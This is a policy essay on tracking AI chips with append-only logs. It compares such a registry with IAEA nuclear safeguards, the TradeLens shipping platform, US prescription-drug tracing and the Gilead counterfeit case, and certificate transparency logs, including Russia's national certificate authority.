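The log would be affordable. Daily readings for 100,000 chips come to 36.5 million entries a year, or about 7 gigabytes at 200 bytes each. Ten million chips would produce about 730 gigabytes a year, less than a tenth of the size of the largest of Let's Encrypt's six-month certificate logs. Companies that wanted to keep their data centre locations private could publish cryptographic commitments in place of the entries, as in key transparency, and open them for auditors.

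Logging a false reading would not correct it. The chip signs the random number, but only the landmark measures the time. If the vendor runs the landmark, it can record a 41-millisecond reply as taking 3 milliseconds. This would be harder if several independent organisations ran the landmarks and each landmark signed its own measurements. A log would also not protect against a stolen chip key, or against a customer who managed to feed false data to the agent on its own server.

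A log would not give Malaysia its list either. A tree head contains no company names, and Malaysian officials could read the entries only if Nvidia or the US government gave them access. With access, they could use the log to check that they were seeing the same records as the Bureau and that nobody had later removed an importer, but the log would not show them importers who had never been entered.

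No bill or proposal in this debate appears to include an append-only log. IAPS would combine location checks with a centralised chip registry but does not describe how to protect the registry from its custodian. CNAS (2025) recommended that companies notify the Bureau of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would give the Bureau more records without giving anyone else a way to check them. Published accounts of the Chip Security Act mention no such safeguard for the records that Commerce could keep under section 6(c). Since those records are optional, Commerce could perhaps keep them in an append-only log and publish the log's tree heads without another law.

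## Nuclear material accountancy compared with transparency logs

Nuclear safeguards are the closest working precedent for a chip registry that rival states would have to trust. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have checked declared stocks of uranium and plutonium since 1962, and several chip proposals are modeled on the agency. Nuclear safeguards rely mainly on measuring and counting the material itself, while a transparency log protects only the records.

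### Accounts, stocktaking and seals

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The bookkeeping starts with each plant's operator. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas, where it can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). A small store might be a single area, and a large plant might have several.

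The operator records every inventory change, such as a delivery, a shipment, plutonium that forms in a reactor or material that decays in storage. Applying these changes to the result of the last stocktaking gives the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The operator periodically measures or counts all the material in the area, which gives the physical inventory. A national authority checks the operator's figures and reports them to the IAEA. Its inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and calculate the book inventory themselves. They then count, weigh and sample the material, usually during or soon after the operator's stocktaking.

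The accounting rules resemble an append-only log in that an operator who corrects a mistake has to identify the earlier entry. The IAEA also receives its own copy of each report, so a state that rewrote last year's accounts would contradict the reports it had already sent. Other governments can't easily check that the IAEA's archive has stayed the same, because the reports are confidential. Published tree heads would let them check this without seeing any state's figures.

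Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and seals. The simplest seal is a loop of wire or fibre with a unique number and markings, which nobody can open without leaving a trace. A more advanced type uses a battery-powered electronic circuit to monitor a fibre-optic loop and record each opening and closing, with cryptography to protect the data. Inspectors also examine the container itself, since a thief could cut through the back and leave the seal intact. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, because a worker may have damaged it by accident, so inspectors measure the contents again.

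Seals could help with boxed servers, which can't respond to a cryptographic check while they are switched off. An inspector could unpack and test a sample, seal the crates, and check only the seals on the next visit. Seals would work less well in a running data centre, where technicians open the servers to replace parts.

### The balance equation at a large plant

At the end of each accounting period, the operator works out how much material is missing:

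material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

The result, known as MUF, is the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory. Suppose a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, has the following accounts for one year.

| Entry | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 kg |
| Additions | 8,000 kg |
| Removals | 7,940 kg |
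| Closing stock | 520 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 40 kg |

The IAEA sets the "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The plant's records show a loss of enough plutonium for five bombs.

However, the plutonium in such a plant is mostly in solution, spread through tanks and pipes, so every figure in the account has measurement error. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1 per cent for a plutonium reprocessing plant, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. That is 80 kg for this plant, or ten significant quantities, so error alone could easily explain a shortfall of 40 kg. If inspectors treated only results more than three standard deviations from zero as significant, a shortfall would have to exceed 240 kg to count.

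A thief who took 8 kg would shift the expected result by only a tenth of a standard deviation. If the test had a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the theft would raise the chance of an alarm to about 1.3 per cent. Closing the accounts every month would reduce the error to around 6.7 kg, because each balance would cover only about 667 kg. Inspectors would then have about a 13 per cent chance of detecting 8 kg stolen in a single month. A thief could still take less than a kilogram a month, which is why large plants need cameras, seals and continuous monitoring as well as accounts.

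The agency also has timeliness goals, under which inspectors check material more often if a state could divert it and turn it into the metal parts of a bomb more quickly. The IAEA estimates that this conversion would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

Chips are whole items, so their accounts have no measurement error. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships out 500. If it ends the year with 11,490, ten chips are missing. The IAEA expects the balance for whole items to be zero and investigates any other result. A chip inspector could also list the serial numbers of the ten missing chips.

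A chip agreement would need its own significant quantity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on uses of AI computing power that take thousands of chips and several months. On that basis, the significant quantity might be a few thousand chips. Diverted chips don't need conversion, but their new owner would have to run them for months, so a monthly check could still be timely.

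### Ways to hide missing stock

A holder who removes material can adjust the accounts so that the loss appears unexplained, and hope that inspectors attribute it to measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). It would be hard to do with chips, because even one missing chip would be noticeable.

The holder could instead disguise the loss as waste. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips scraps 3,000 broken ones in a year but reports scrapping 5,000. It can sell the other 2,000 and its books will balance. The IAEA warns that nuclear operators could use unverified waste figures in the same way. A chip registry could require owners to hand over scrapped chips, so that inspectors could read the fused identifiers before destroying the chips.

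Alternatively, the holder can remove the material and leave the accounts unchanged. The accounts then overstate the stock, and the IAEA notes that the only way to find out is to measure what is in the containers. This kind of diversion is called "diversion into D", after the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's. The holder might replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, much as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used replica servers.

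A holder could falsify only part of an item, for example by taking four of the eight processors out of a server and leaving the rest running. An inspector who checked only that the server switched on would miss this, so the test has to cover individual processors.

A nuclear operator could also conceal a diversion by borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, which the IAEA lists as a known method. This would work poorly for chips, because borrowed chips would have the wrong identifiers.

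### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't test every item, so they choose a random sample. Suppose a site declares N chips, of which r are fakes, and the inspectors test n. Each fake has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All r fakes escape with a probability of approximately

(1 − n/N)ʳ.

If the inspectors are willing to accept a probability β of missing every fake, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

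n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r)).

The IAEA uses this formula and rounds the answer up. With 10,000 chips, 500 fakes and β at 5 per cent, n is 59.7. Checking 60 chips therefore gives inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

| Fakes among 10,000 chips | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 60 |
| 100 | 296 |
| 50 | 582 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

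The number of checks needed depends far more on the share of fakes than on the size of the stock. If 50,000 of a million chips were fake, 60 checks would still be enough. But an agreement would probably be concerned with a fixed number of chips, such as the few thousand suggested above. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 5,000 fakes among ten million chips, inspectors would need to check 5,990.

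Shavit's estimate of 232,000 checks a year is much higher because he wants to catch forbidden training runs. On his assumptions, a developer could finish such a run in a month with about 1,300 of the world's ten million chips, and inspectors would have to draw a new sample every month.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every fake they test. If they recognised only 80 per cent of them, 60 checks in the first example would give about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

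The holder also must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose. A log could help because the holder would commit to its full list of chips in a signed tree head before the inspectors drew their sample. The holder could not then claim to have already sold a chip that it did not want inspected.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Inspectors can sample only the material they know about. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared material, mainly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and reported no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at sites Iraq had never declared, and some in parts of Tuwaitha that the IAEA did not routinely inspect.

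An append-only log would not have exposed the programme, because Iraq had never declared it.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the system before 1991 as a distinct stage in the history of safeguards. The IAEA says it had focused mainly on material at declared sites until it discovered undeclared activities in some states. In 1993 it began a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could make some changes under its existing agreements, but others required new legal powers, so in 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept.

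A state with an Additional Protocol must declare not only its stock of nuclear material but also its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, and trade in certain equipment, such as large quantities of zirconium tubes for reactors. Inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with clean cotton cloths. A laboratory then checks the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which can reveal what people did in the building long after the material has gone.

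The IAEA words its findings according to how much it can check. In about 2022, it concluded for 72 countries that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. It vouched only for the declared material in another 60 countries, where it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared, and in 45 countries with comprehensive safeguards but no Additional Protocol. A chip registry could likewise avoid reporting "all chips accounted for" when inspectors had checked only the declared ones.

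Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. Inspectors would have to verify what declared data centres were doing, and also establish that nobody had a hidden data centre or a large number of chips spread over many small sites. To find hidden chips, they suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. A hidden data centre would need builders, maintenance staff, security guards and purchasing staff. Suppliers of chips, electricity and equipment might notice it too. Whether any of these people would report it depends partly on their loyalty and on how many accomplices the project needs.

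A chip agreement could also borrow the Additional Protocol's approach to equipment. It might require reports on sales of high-bandwidth memory, server racks and large transformers, which a secret data centre would need in addition to chips. A company that bought racks but declared no chips would then attract attention.

### SLAFKA, a shared ledger for nuclear records

Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, has experimented with a shared ledger for its safeguards records. In 2019 it partnered with the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, to build a prototype called SLAFKA. STUK kept its accounts in a central database named SAFKA, and the prototype's name comes from "shared ledger SAFKA", according to Cindy Vestergaard, who directed the Stimson Center's work on blockchains.

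Finland was building a permanent underground store for used nuclear fuel. Once the fuel is sealed in, inspectors can't easily measure it again, so later generations will have to depend on the records. STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, told Nuclear Engineering International that it wanted to learn whether a blockchain could solve the problems of keeping such records for a very long time.

SLAFKA runs on Hyperledger Fabric, software for blockchains that only approved members can join. According to the Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control*, members can add entries but not edit old ones. When one plant sends fuel to another, the process works as follows:

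1. The sender records the shipment.
2. The receiving plant, which can see material on its way to it, records the delivery.
3. The regulator, which can see every transaction, inspects the fuel and marks the entry as verified.

Each plant sees only the material it holds or is about to receive. The ledger links each shipment to its delivery, which helps regulators, who otherwise have the difficult task of matching separate reports from the sender and receiver. According to the Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial*, only the regulator can mark an entry as verified, which it does when it physically checks the material's location and composition.

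The partners demonstrated the system in Helsinki on 10 March 2020 (Stimson Center, *Blockchain Prototype for Safeguarding Nuclear Material Unveiled & Demonstrated*, 2020). In one published scenario, a plant splits a batch of material in two and ships the parts to two other plants, and the parts eventually come back together at one of them. This tests the bookkeeping, but not what would happen if an operator or the regulator tried to cheat.

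SLAFKA then entered a pilot phase but appears never to have replaced STUK's own database. The project's page on the Stimson Center website, *SLAFKA Prototype*, still describes it as a prototype. SLAFKA showed that a regulator can work with engineers to build such a ledger, but there is little evidence of how one would perform in daily use.

A chip log could adopt two of its features. The visibility rule would let a buyer track chips being shipped to it without seeing competitors' stock. The verification mark would distinguish what a company had reported from what an inspector had seen, though its reliability would depend on the quality of the inspection. The custodian could also publish the share of entries that someone had physically checked.

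### Where chips are easier to track, and where they are harder

The table compares nuclear accounts and certificate logs with a possible chip registry that uses a log.

| | Nuclear accounts | Certificate logs | Chip registry with a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entries | Plant operators, through a national authority | Mostly certificate authorities | Chip makers, sellers and owners |
| Who reads them | The national authority and the IAEA | Anyone | Officials and inspectors |
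| How entries stay confidential | Only officials see the reports | They don't | Outsiders see only hashes or commitments |
| What detects a false entry | Measuring and counting the material | A domain's owner, or another reader | Testing a random sample of chips |
| What finds undeclared stock | Environmental samples and wider access | Nothing, but browsers reject unlogged certificates | Factory counts, heat, whistleblowers |
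| What happens to a cheat | The IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council | Browser makers stop trusting the authority | Possibly no more chips |

The penalties differ in speed and certainty. A few browser makers can withdraw trust from a certificate authority on their own, but the Security Council has to agree before it acts against a state, and any of its five permanent members can block a decision. Penalties for chip owners could fall somewhere in between, because owners regularly need new chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes barring states without certified regulation of advanced AI from importing advanced chips. An import ban would have less effect on a country that could make its own.

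Chips are easier to inspect than nuclear material in several ways. They are whole items with identifiers, and they don't change form. A reactor produces new plutonium as it runs, so its operator has to calculate how much there is, but a chip can't produce another chip. The chip supply chain is also narrower. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Inspectors could therefore count nearly all new chips at a handful of factories.

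Chips become harder to track once they leave the factory because there are millions of them and they travel as ordinary freight. Nuclear inspectors can put radiation detectors at a gate to detect plutonium leaving, but chips emit no radiation that distinguishes them from other electronics. Chips also leave no telltale particles, so an inspector who swabbed an empty warehouse would learn nothing about the servers it had held.

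Chips give off heat when they are running but not when they are in storage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres. Electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and the paper found no published study of how often methods based on electricity use raise false alarms.

The nuclear precedent is also weakest for the countries that would matter most in a chip agreement. The US and China are both nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, so they accept safeguards voluntarily and only at some sites. For 2024, the IAEA's finding for the US, China, France, Russia and the UK covered only material in "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A chip registry that covered every large data centre in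 the US and China would require both governments to accept more than they ever have for nuclear material.

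## Two shared records for physical goods: shipping containers and prescription drugs

Governments run nuclear safeguards, but the companies that handle AI chips, including server builders, distributors and resellers, are commercial rivals. Two other industries have tried to keep shared records of goods that rivals handle. In shipping, Maersk and IBM announced TradeLens, a platform that companies could choose to join, in 2018 and closed it in early 2023. In the United States, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies to trace prescription drugs.

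### TradeLens

TradeLens recorded shipments and container movements, and carried the documents that shippers, shipping lines, freight forwarders, ports and customs offices exchange about them. IBM and a division of Maersk, the Danish shipping group, built it on a blockchain. It was meant to bring all the world's maritime logistics into a single system, according to PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens*.

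ABI Research, a consultancy, reports that by mid-2019 five of the six largest ocean carriers, which accounted for more than half of the world's container volume, were using the platform. This may overstate how much they used it, because two of Maersk's competitors, Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express, did not complete their integration until June 2021, according to IBM (2021).

IBM described TradeLens as "open and neutral", but Maersk's rivals had reason to hesitate because joining meant sending data about their customers' cargo to a platform that Maersk had helped build and hoped to profit from. The blockchain could address only part of this worry. If other carriers ran enough of the nodes, the computers that store the records and approve new ones, Maersk could not have rewritten an entry alone. But running a node would not by itself have given a carrier any say over the platform's fees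 or future.

On 29 November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they were withdrawing TradeLens and planned to take it offline by the end of March 2023. Maersk (2022) said that the platform worked, but that "full global industry collaboration has not been achieved" and the business had therefore not become commercially viable. This is the owner's account, and it does not explain why other companies held back.

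A shared record loses much of its value when even a few companies are missing. Suppose a container passes through six organisations, and each has an 80 per cent chance of having joined. The chance that all six have joined is about 26 per cent (0.8⁶), so roughly three containers in four would have a gap in their history. Even at 95 per cent, about a quarter would. A voluntary chip registry would also have gaps where records are most needed, because resellers who supplied smugglers would be the least likely to join.

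A chip registry would also have to stay available even if its operator lost interest in running it. Officials may need to look up a chip's first buyer years after the sale, so they could not rely on a commercial service whose owners might close it in four months.

### How American companies trace a drug

Under the US drug law, manufacturers mark each package with a square barcode that contains a product number, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date, according to Freyr Solutions' *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers*. A lot is a production batch, so thousands of bottles may share a lot number, but each has its own serial number.

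When a company resells the package, it sends the buyer an electronic record of the transaction and a statement vouching for the sale. Mondaq's *FDA Extends DSCSA Exemption For Small Pharmacies Through November 27, 2027* explains that companies must be able to receive, keep and retrieve these records. Each company holds only the records of its own purchases and sales and does not send them to a central database, so anyone who wants a bottle's full history has to assemble it from different companies' records.

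Suppose a pharmacist finds the wrong tablets in a sealed bottle. An investigator could trace the bottle as follows:

1. The investigator asks the pharmacy who sold it the bottle, and the pharmacy names a wholesaler.
2. The wholesaler names the distributor that supplied it.
3. The distributor says that it bought the bottle from the manufacturer.
4. The manufacturer checks whether it ever sold that bottle to that distributor.

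Regulators can make such requests during a recall or when they investigate a suspect product, according to Faegre Drinker (2024). Pharmacies have to keep their records for six years and answer a regulator within two business days, according to LSPedia's *The FDA Just Extended the Small Dispenser DSCSA Exemption* (2026). If all four companies took that long, the trace would take eight business days. An investigator can save time by starting from both ends, asking the manufacturer for its first buyer and the pharmacy for its supplier. The two traces will not connect if somebody has forged part of the history.

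The investigator also has to know whom to contact. In early 2026 regulators began using Pulse, a platform from the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), to help identify suspect products. It lists companies' licences and preferred contacts, and carries messages between them. Pharmacies could open accounts from July, and NABP (2026) planned to invite distributors in the autumn.

Keeping the records dispersed appeals to rival firms because no wholesaler has to show its sales to a competitor and no custodian can alter everyone's history at once. The buyer and the seller each have a record of the same sale, so if one changes its copy, the two records will no longer match. But nobody can add up a suspicious buyer's purchases without asking all its suppliers, and the trace stops at the first company that refuses to answer, has closed or has lost its files.

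### Thirteen years of deadlines

Congress passed the law in 2013 and gave the industry ten years to prepare for electronic tracing of individual packages. After hearing from pharmacy organisations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) postponed enforcement by a year, to November 2024, and then granted a series of exemptions.

| Companies | End of their exemption |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
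| Wholesale distributors | 27 August 2025 |
| Pharmacies with 26 or more full-time employees | 27 November 2025 |
| Small pharmacies | 27 November 2026, later moved to 27 November 2027 |

According to FDA's *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond the Stabilization Period*, the first three exemptions covered only companies that still had trouble exchanging data even though they had connected their systems to their trading partners' or documented their efforts to do so. The agency wanted to avoid interrupting the supply of medicines. It announced the latest extension for small pharmacies on 6 August 2026, more than three months before the previous deadline in November 2026, according to NABP's *August 2026 Electronic Mailbags* (2026).

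Little is known about how many companies comply. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* mentions "numerous" requests for individual waivers but gives no count. The agency is still assessing whether small pharmacies can trace packages electronically, and asked them to complete a survey by 22 September 2026. More than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers responded, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), a notice from NCPA, an association of independent pharmacies. That figure doesn't measure how many were ready.

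The drug-tracking system has at least survived, because it is compulsory. Drug companies that found it expensive could delay, but they could not end it as Maersk and IBM ended TradeLens. A compulsory chip registry might start faster because it would have only a handful of manufacturers to connect, but small resellers could struggle as small pharmacies have.

An exemption for small buyers in a chip registry would need a different threshold from the one used for pharmacies. The FDA counts a pharmacy as small if the company that owns it has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians. If a chip registry exempted buyers by number of staff, a front company with three employees could order thousands of chips without reporting them. A threshold based on the number of chips bought would be safer, provided officials added together the purchases of companies with the same owner.

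### HIV medicines with forged histories

In August 2020 a pharmacy in California reported that a patient had returned a bottle of Biktarvy, an HIV treatment made by Gilead Sciences, because it contained a different drug. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland. More complaints followed. Some bottles contained Seroquel, an antipsychotic, and one patient who took it lost consciousness for 24 hours.

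Drugs at that time travelled with a document called a pedigree, which listed every sale back to the manufacturer. Gilead's *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) says the company asked Safe Chain for the California bottle's pedigree at least five times and did not receive it until 22 February 2021. In the meantime, according to the complaint, Safe Chain bought over 8,000 more bottles of Gilead's HIV medicines from the same supplier, Gentek, for more than $20 million.

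Gilead could disprove the pedigrees using its own records. Susmitha Sunkara, one of the company's quality directors, went through the pedigrees bottle by bottle in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Susmitha Sunkara* (2021).

| Biktarvy lot | First sale listed in the pedigree | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| CDFYCA | Gilead to Drogueria Betances, an authorised distributor, which then sold to Gentek | Gilead sold none of this lot to Betances, and Betances had never supplied Gentek |
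| CCZCBA | Gilead to Gentek | Gilead had never sold Biktarvy to Gentek |
| CDGWZA | Gilead to AmerisourceBergen, January 2021 | Gilead had sold the whole lot by the end of August 2020 |
| CDSFFA | Gilead to AmerisourceBergen, August 2019 | The factory made the lot in December 2019 |

Pharmacists could have detected the second forgery from public information. Gilead sold its HIV medicines to only sixteen American distributors and listed them on its website, and Gentek was not among them. As with Fina's certificates, the evidence was available to people who did not routinely check it.

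In January 2022 Gilead announced that it had found 85,247 tampered or fake bottles of its HIV drugs, which an unauthorised network had sold to pharmacies for more than $250 million over two years (Stempel and Mishra, 2022, *Gilead says counterfeit versions of its HIV drugs ended up with patients*). Gilead (2022) says it worked with US marshals and local police to seize thousands of bottles at 17 locations in eight states. Most of the bottles may have held the right tablets, because Gilead also calls a bottle counterfeit if it contains genuine medicine with a false history, and its complaint alleges wrong tablets in only some of them.

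In October 2025, a jury convicted Safe Chain's owners, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, of crimes including conspiring to traffic in medical products with false documentation. Between April 2020 and September 2021, they had bought more than 28,000 bottles for over $92.8 million and resold them, according to the Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*. The court sentenced them to 18 and 20 years in prison in March 2026, and the case is under appeal.

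Trial exhibits show how casually the conspirators produced the pedigrees. In August 2020 Charles Boyd told a supplier which companies the papers should list, and in what order. Two months later his co-owner Adam Brosius, who has since pleaded guilty to fraud, joked that the supplier should "just fill in whatever info you want", according to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd*.

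These forgeries targeted the old paperwork. Package-level electronic tracing might have stopped some of them, but it has not ended the trade. In April 2026 Gilead sued ten pharmacies and 15 people for allegedly selling diverted HIV medicines on online marketplaces where pharmacies buy from each other, according to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Gilead Sciences, Inc. v. Pain Relief Rx, et al* (2026). Gilead (2026) alleges that the defendants rented shops and put up signs, but left the shelves empty or barely stocked and never opened the doors. If these unproven claims are true, the shops, like the replica servers in the Supermicro case, were meant to make a false buyer look real.

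### What a common log would have added

Gilead accuses Safe Chain of altering one pedigree after the sale, a kind of cheating that an append-only log exposes. On 8 January 2021 Safe Chain sold a bottle to The Medicine Shoppe, a pharmacy in Maryland, with a pedigree that listed a direct sale from Gilead to Gentek. The version that Gilead received in February added a step in which Gilead first sold the bottle to Drogueria Betances. It also supplied a missing date and reference number. The file's metadata gave its creation date as 19 February.

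Gilead discovered the change because the pharmacy still had the January version and handed it over. Dispersed records are supposed to work this way, but Gilead was partly lucky. It was also suing The Medicine Shoppe, which it accused of knowingly buying counterfeits, and a pharmacy in that position might have deleted the file. Metadata is also easy to fake. If Safe Chain had been required to log a hash of each pedigree on the day of the sale, the February version would not have matched the logged hash, whatever the pharmacy had done with its copy.

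Companies could get this protection by keeping their own files, as drug companies do now, and sending only hashes to a common log. For chips, rival firms might accept this more readily than a shared database. An investigator would still have to ask each company for its files.

The log would not have corrected the January version, which was already false. Safe Chain could include an invented sale by Gilead because the last seller supplied the whole history and Gilead didn't have to agree to being named. Signed handovers, which Cankaya recommends for chips, would have blocked this forgery because Gentek could not have produced Gilead's signature.

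Signatures would not be enough to stop a smuggler who had a genuine item with a genuine history. One of Safe Chain's suppliers testified that he bought HIV medicines from patients on the street, removed the prescription labels and shipped the bottles in used cardboard boxes. The true history of such a bottle ends at the pharmacy that first dispensed it. If a later buyer asks the manufacturer only whether the serial number is real, the manufacturer will say yes. In a common log arranged by serial number, the buyer could also see that the last recorded holder was a pharmacy and that there was no recorded transfer to the seller. With dispersed records, the buyer would have to trace the bottle forward from the manufacturer to learn this, and few buyers would do that for every purchase.

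The HIV drug fraud was discovered because patients opened bottles and found the wrong tablets. But a company in China that buys smuggled processors receives the product it ordered, so it has no reason to complain.

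## Who would run the logs of an international chip registry

Maersk's rivals hesitated to join a platform that Maersk had helped build, and a state would have stronger reasons to distrust a chip registry that another state controlled. An append-only log reduces the need for trust, but someone still has to run it and decide which witnesses to accept.

### How Google and Apple choose log operators

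On the web, a few American companies do most of the logging. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) found that Google's logs held 73 per cent of the certificates it examined, Cloudflare's two-thirds and DigiCert's about half. (The shares overlap because each certificate was in at least two logs.) The five organisations that Ristić lists as holding most of the world's certificates are all based in the United States. Smaller operators elsewhere include TrustAsia, a Chinese certificate authority, and IPng Networks, a Swiss firm that names three people as its operators.

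Habit helps keep logging concentrated among a few operators. In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, Valsorda (2026) counted the log promises in each day's new certificates and found that only Let's Encrypt spread them evenly among the available logs. Sectigo used one Google log and one of its own. A Sectigo engineer replied that the company kept a fixed list of logs and usually changed it only when a log was down or performing poorly. Four years after Chrome stopped requiring every certificate to have a promise from a Google log, Google's own certificate authority was still using submission software written for that rule. If a chip registry started with one or two national operators, moving away from them might also be hard.

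An organisation that wants Chrome to accept its log applies to Google on a public issue tracker. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, the applicant asserts that it is independent of all existing operators, and it must report any later change. Google then monitors the log, runs random tests, and checks that every reader gets the same version. It can remove a log "at any time, and for any reason". Apple runs a similar programme and can also reject or retire a log at its discretion. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, relies on Google's list but may itself disqualify a log (Wilson, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, 2026).

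This arrangement gives the browser makers about as much power as the operators. It also depends on the browser makers' judgement of which operators are independent. Google Chrome treats two operators as distinct if they have separate entries in Google's list. States would probably want a stricter test for a chip registry, because two witnesses with different names might be funded by the same government or rent servers from the same cloud company.

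The US and China would need to agree on a single list of acceptable witnesses. If each kept its own list, American officials might accept proofs that Chinese officials rejected. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes a similar problem, in which Chrome accepted new DigiCert logs before Apple did, so certificates that relied on those logs did not work on Apple devices.

Google has struggled to enforce its rules because there are so few log operators. According to a message in the mailing-list thread *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, four of the six operators then on Chrome's list ran heavily used logs that fell below the required 99 per cent uptime. Chrome's staff had been "quite lax on enforcement", and suspending all those logs would have left certificate authorities with too few places to submit certificates. Google could be stricter with newcomers, and in March 2026 it rejected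 Cloudflare's new static logs over intermittent outages, as a Cloudflare engineer explained in the thread *Static CT Logs* (Vasily, 2026).

The shortage of log operators should ease now that running a log costs so little. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Valsorda calls the list of operators "uncomfortably short" and tries to recruit more. A log needs one server with four processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory, and one person working business hours could probably meet the uptime target. Money would be even less of an obstacle for a chip registry, but its operators would have to be acceptable to rival governments.

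### Russia's separate certificate system

According to *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions* (Böck, 2022), DigiCert, Sectigo and other certificate authorities revoked the certificates of Russian organisations or refused to issue new ones after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Russian government responded by creating a national certificate authority. Russian users could install its root certificate in their existing browser or switch to a Russian browser, Yandex Browser or Atom.

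Critics feared that the state would use the new authority to intercept traffic, since the authority could issue a false certificate for any foreign website. Kazakhstan had earlier raised the same fear by asking its citizens to install a state root certificate. To limit this risk, Yandex at first had its browser accept the authority's certificates only for domains on a public list, according to its *National certification authority certificates*. For certificates issued after 19 May 2022, the browser requires an entry in a public log.

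Yandex runs that log. Under Yandex's *Certificate Transparency policy*, the browser currently accepts a certificate from the national authority with a promise from the Yandex log alone. A second promise, from another log on Yandex's list, is due to become compulsory "soon". The rest of the policy closely resembles Google's. Operators must keep their logs running 99 per cent of the time, show every reader the same version and declare themselves independent. Yandex can remove a log that breaks the rules.

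The Russian system uses the same technology as Certificate Transparency but has fewer independent parties. The state controls the certificate authority, and Yandex, a Russian company, makes the browser and runs the log that the browser requires. If a Russian agency could compel both organizations to cooperate, the authority could issue a forged certificate and Yandex could leave it out of the log. Böck describes interception as a concern but gives no case of it.

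People who install the Russian root in Chrome have even less protection, because Chrome requires logging only for publicly trusted certificates. On a Mozilla mailing list, MCC CS (2022, *Russia preparing for MitM*) suggested that browser makers limit the root to listed websites or to addresses ending in .ru. The poster argued that blocking it completely could leave Russian users worse off if Russian companies lost their Western certificates.

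Russian organisations have continued to lose their SSL certificates. On 13 June 2026 another authority, GlobalSign, began a mass revocation that affected 15,000 to 20,000 domains (Antipov, *GlobalSign начал отзывать SSL-сертификаты у российских компаний*, 2026). In November a Russian domain registrar warned that dozens of organisations under EU and US sanctions could lose theirs too (Kommersant, *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности*, 2026).

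Russia built its own system because foreign companies could cut off its websites even if every log operator followed the rules. A chip registry could drive states away for the same reason if buyers needed an entry to purchase or repair chips and rivals could refuse to make one. The agreement could reduce this risk by requiring operators to record every properly signed transfer, including those that some members considered illegal. An entry would then show who held the chip but would not mean the sale was approved, and each government could still apply its own sanctions.

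### What a home government could order

If a government orders a log operator on its territory to help it cheat or spy, whether other states could find out depends on what it tells the operator to do.

| Order | Would the log expose it? |
|---|---|
| Change or delete an old entry | Yes, if outsiders kept an earlier tree head |
| Show different readers different versions | Yes, if enough witnesses are honest |
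| Leave out a new transfer | Only if someone with a receipt complains |
| Add a false transfer | Only if the owner checks, or the rules require the owner's signature |
| Stop updating the log | Yes, because everyone sees the tree heads stop |
| Secretly hand over the entries | No |

Every proof would still verify after the operator handed over copies of the entries, because copying them does not change the log. Governments already have broad powers to compel this kind of disclosure. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that US companies store abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

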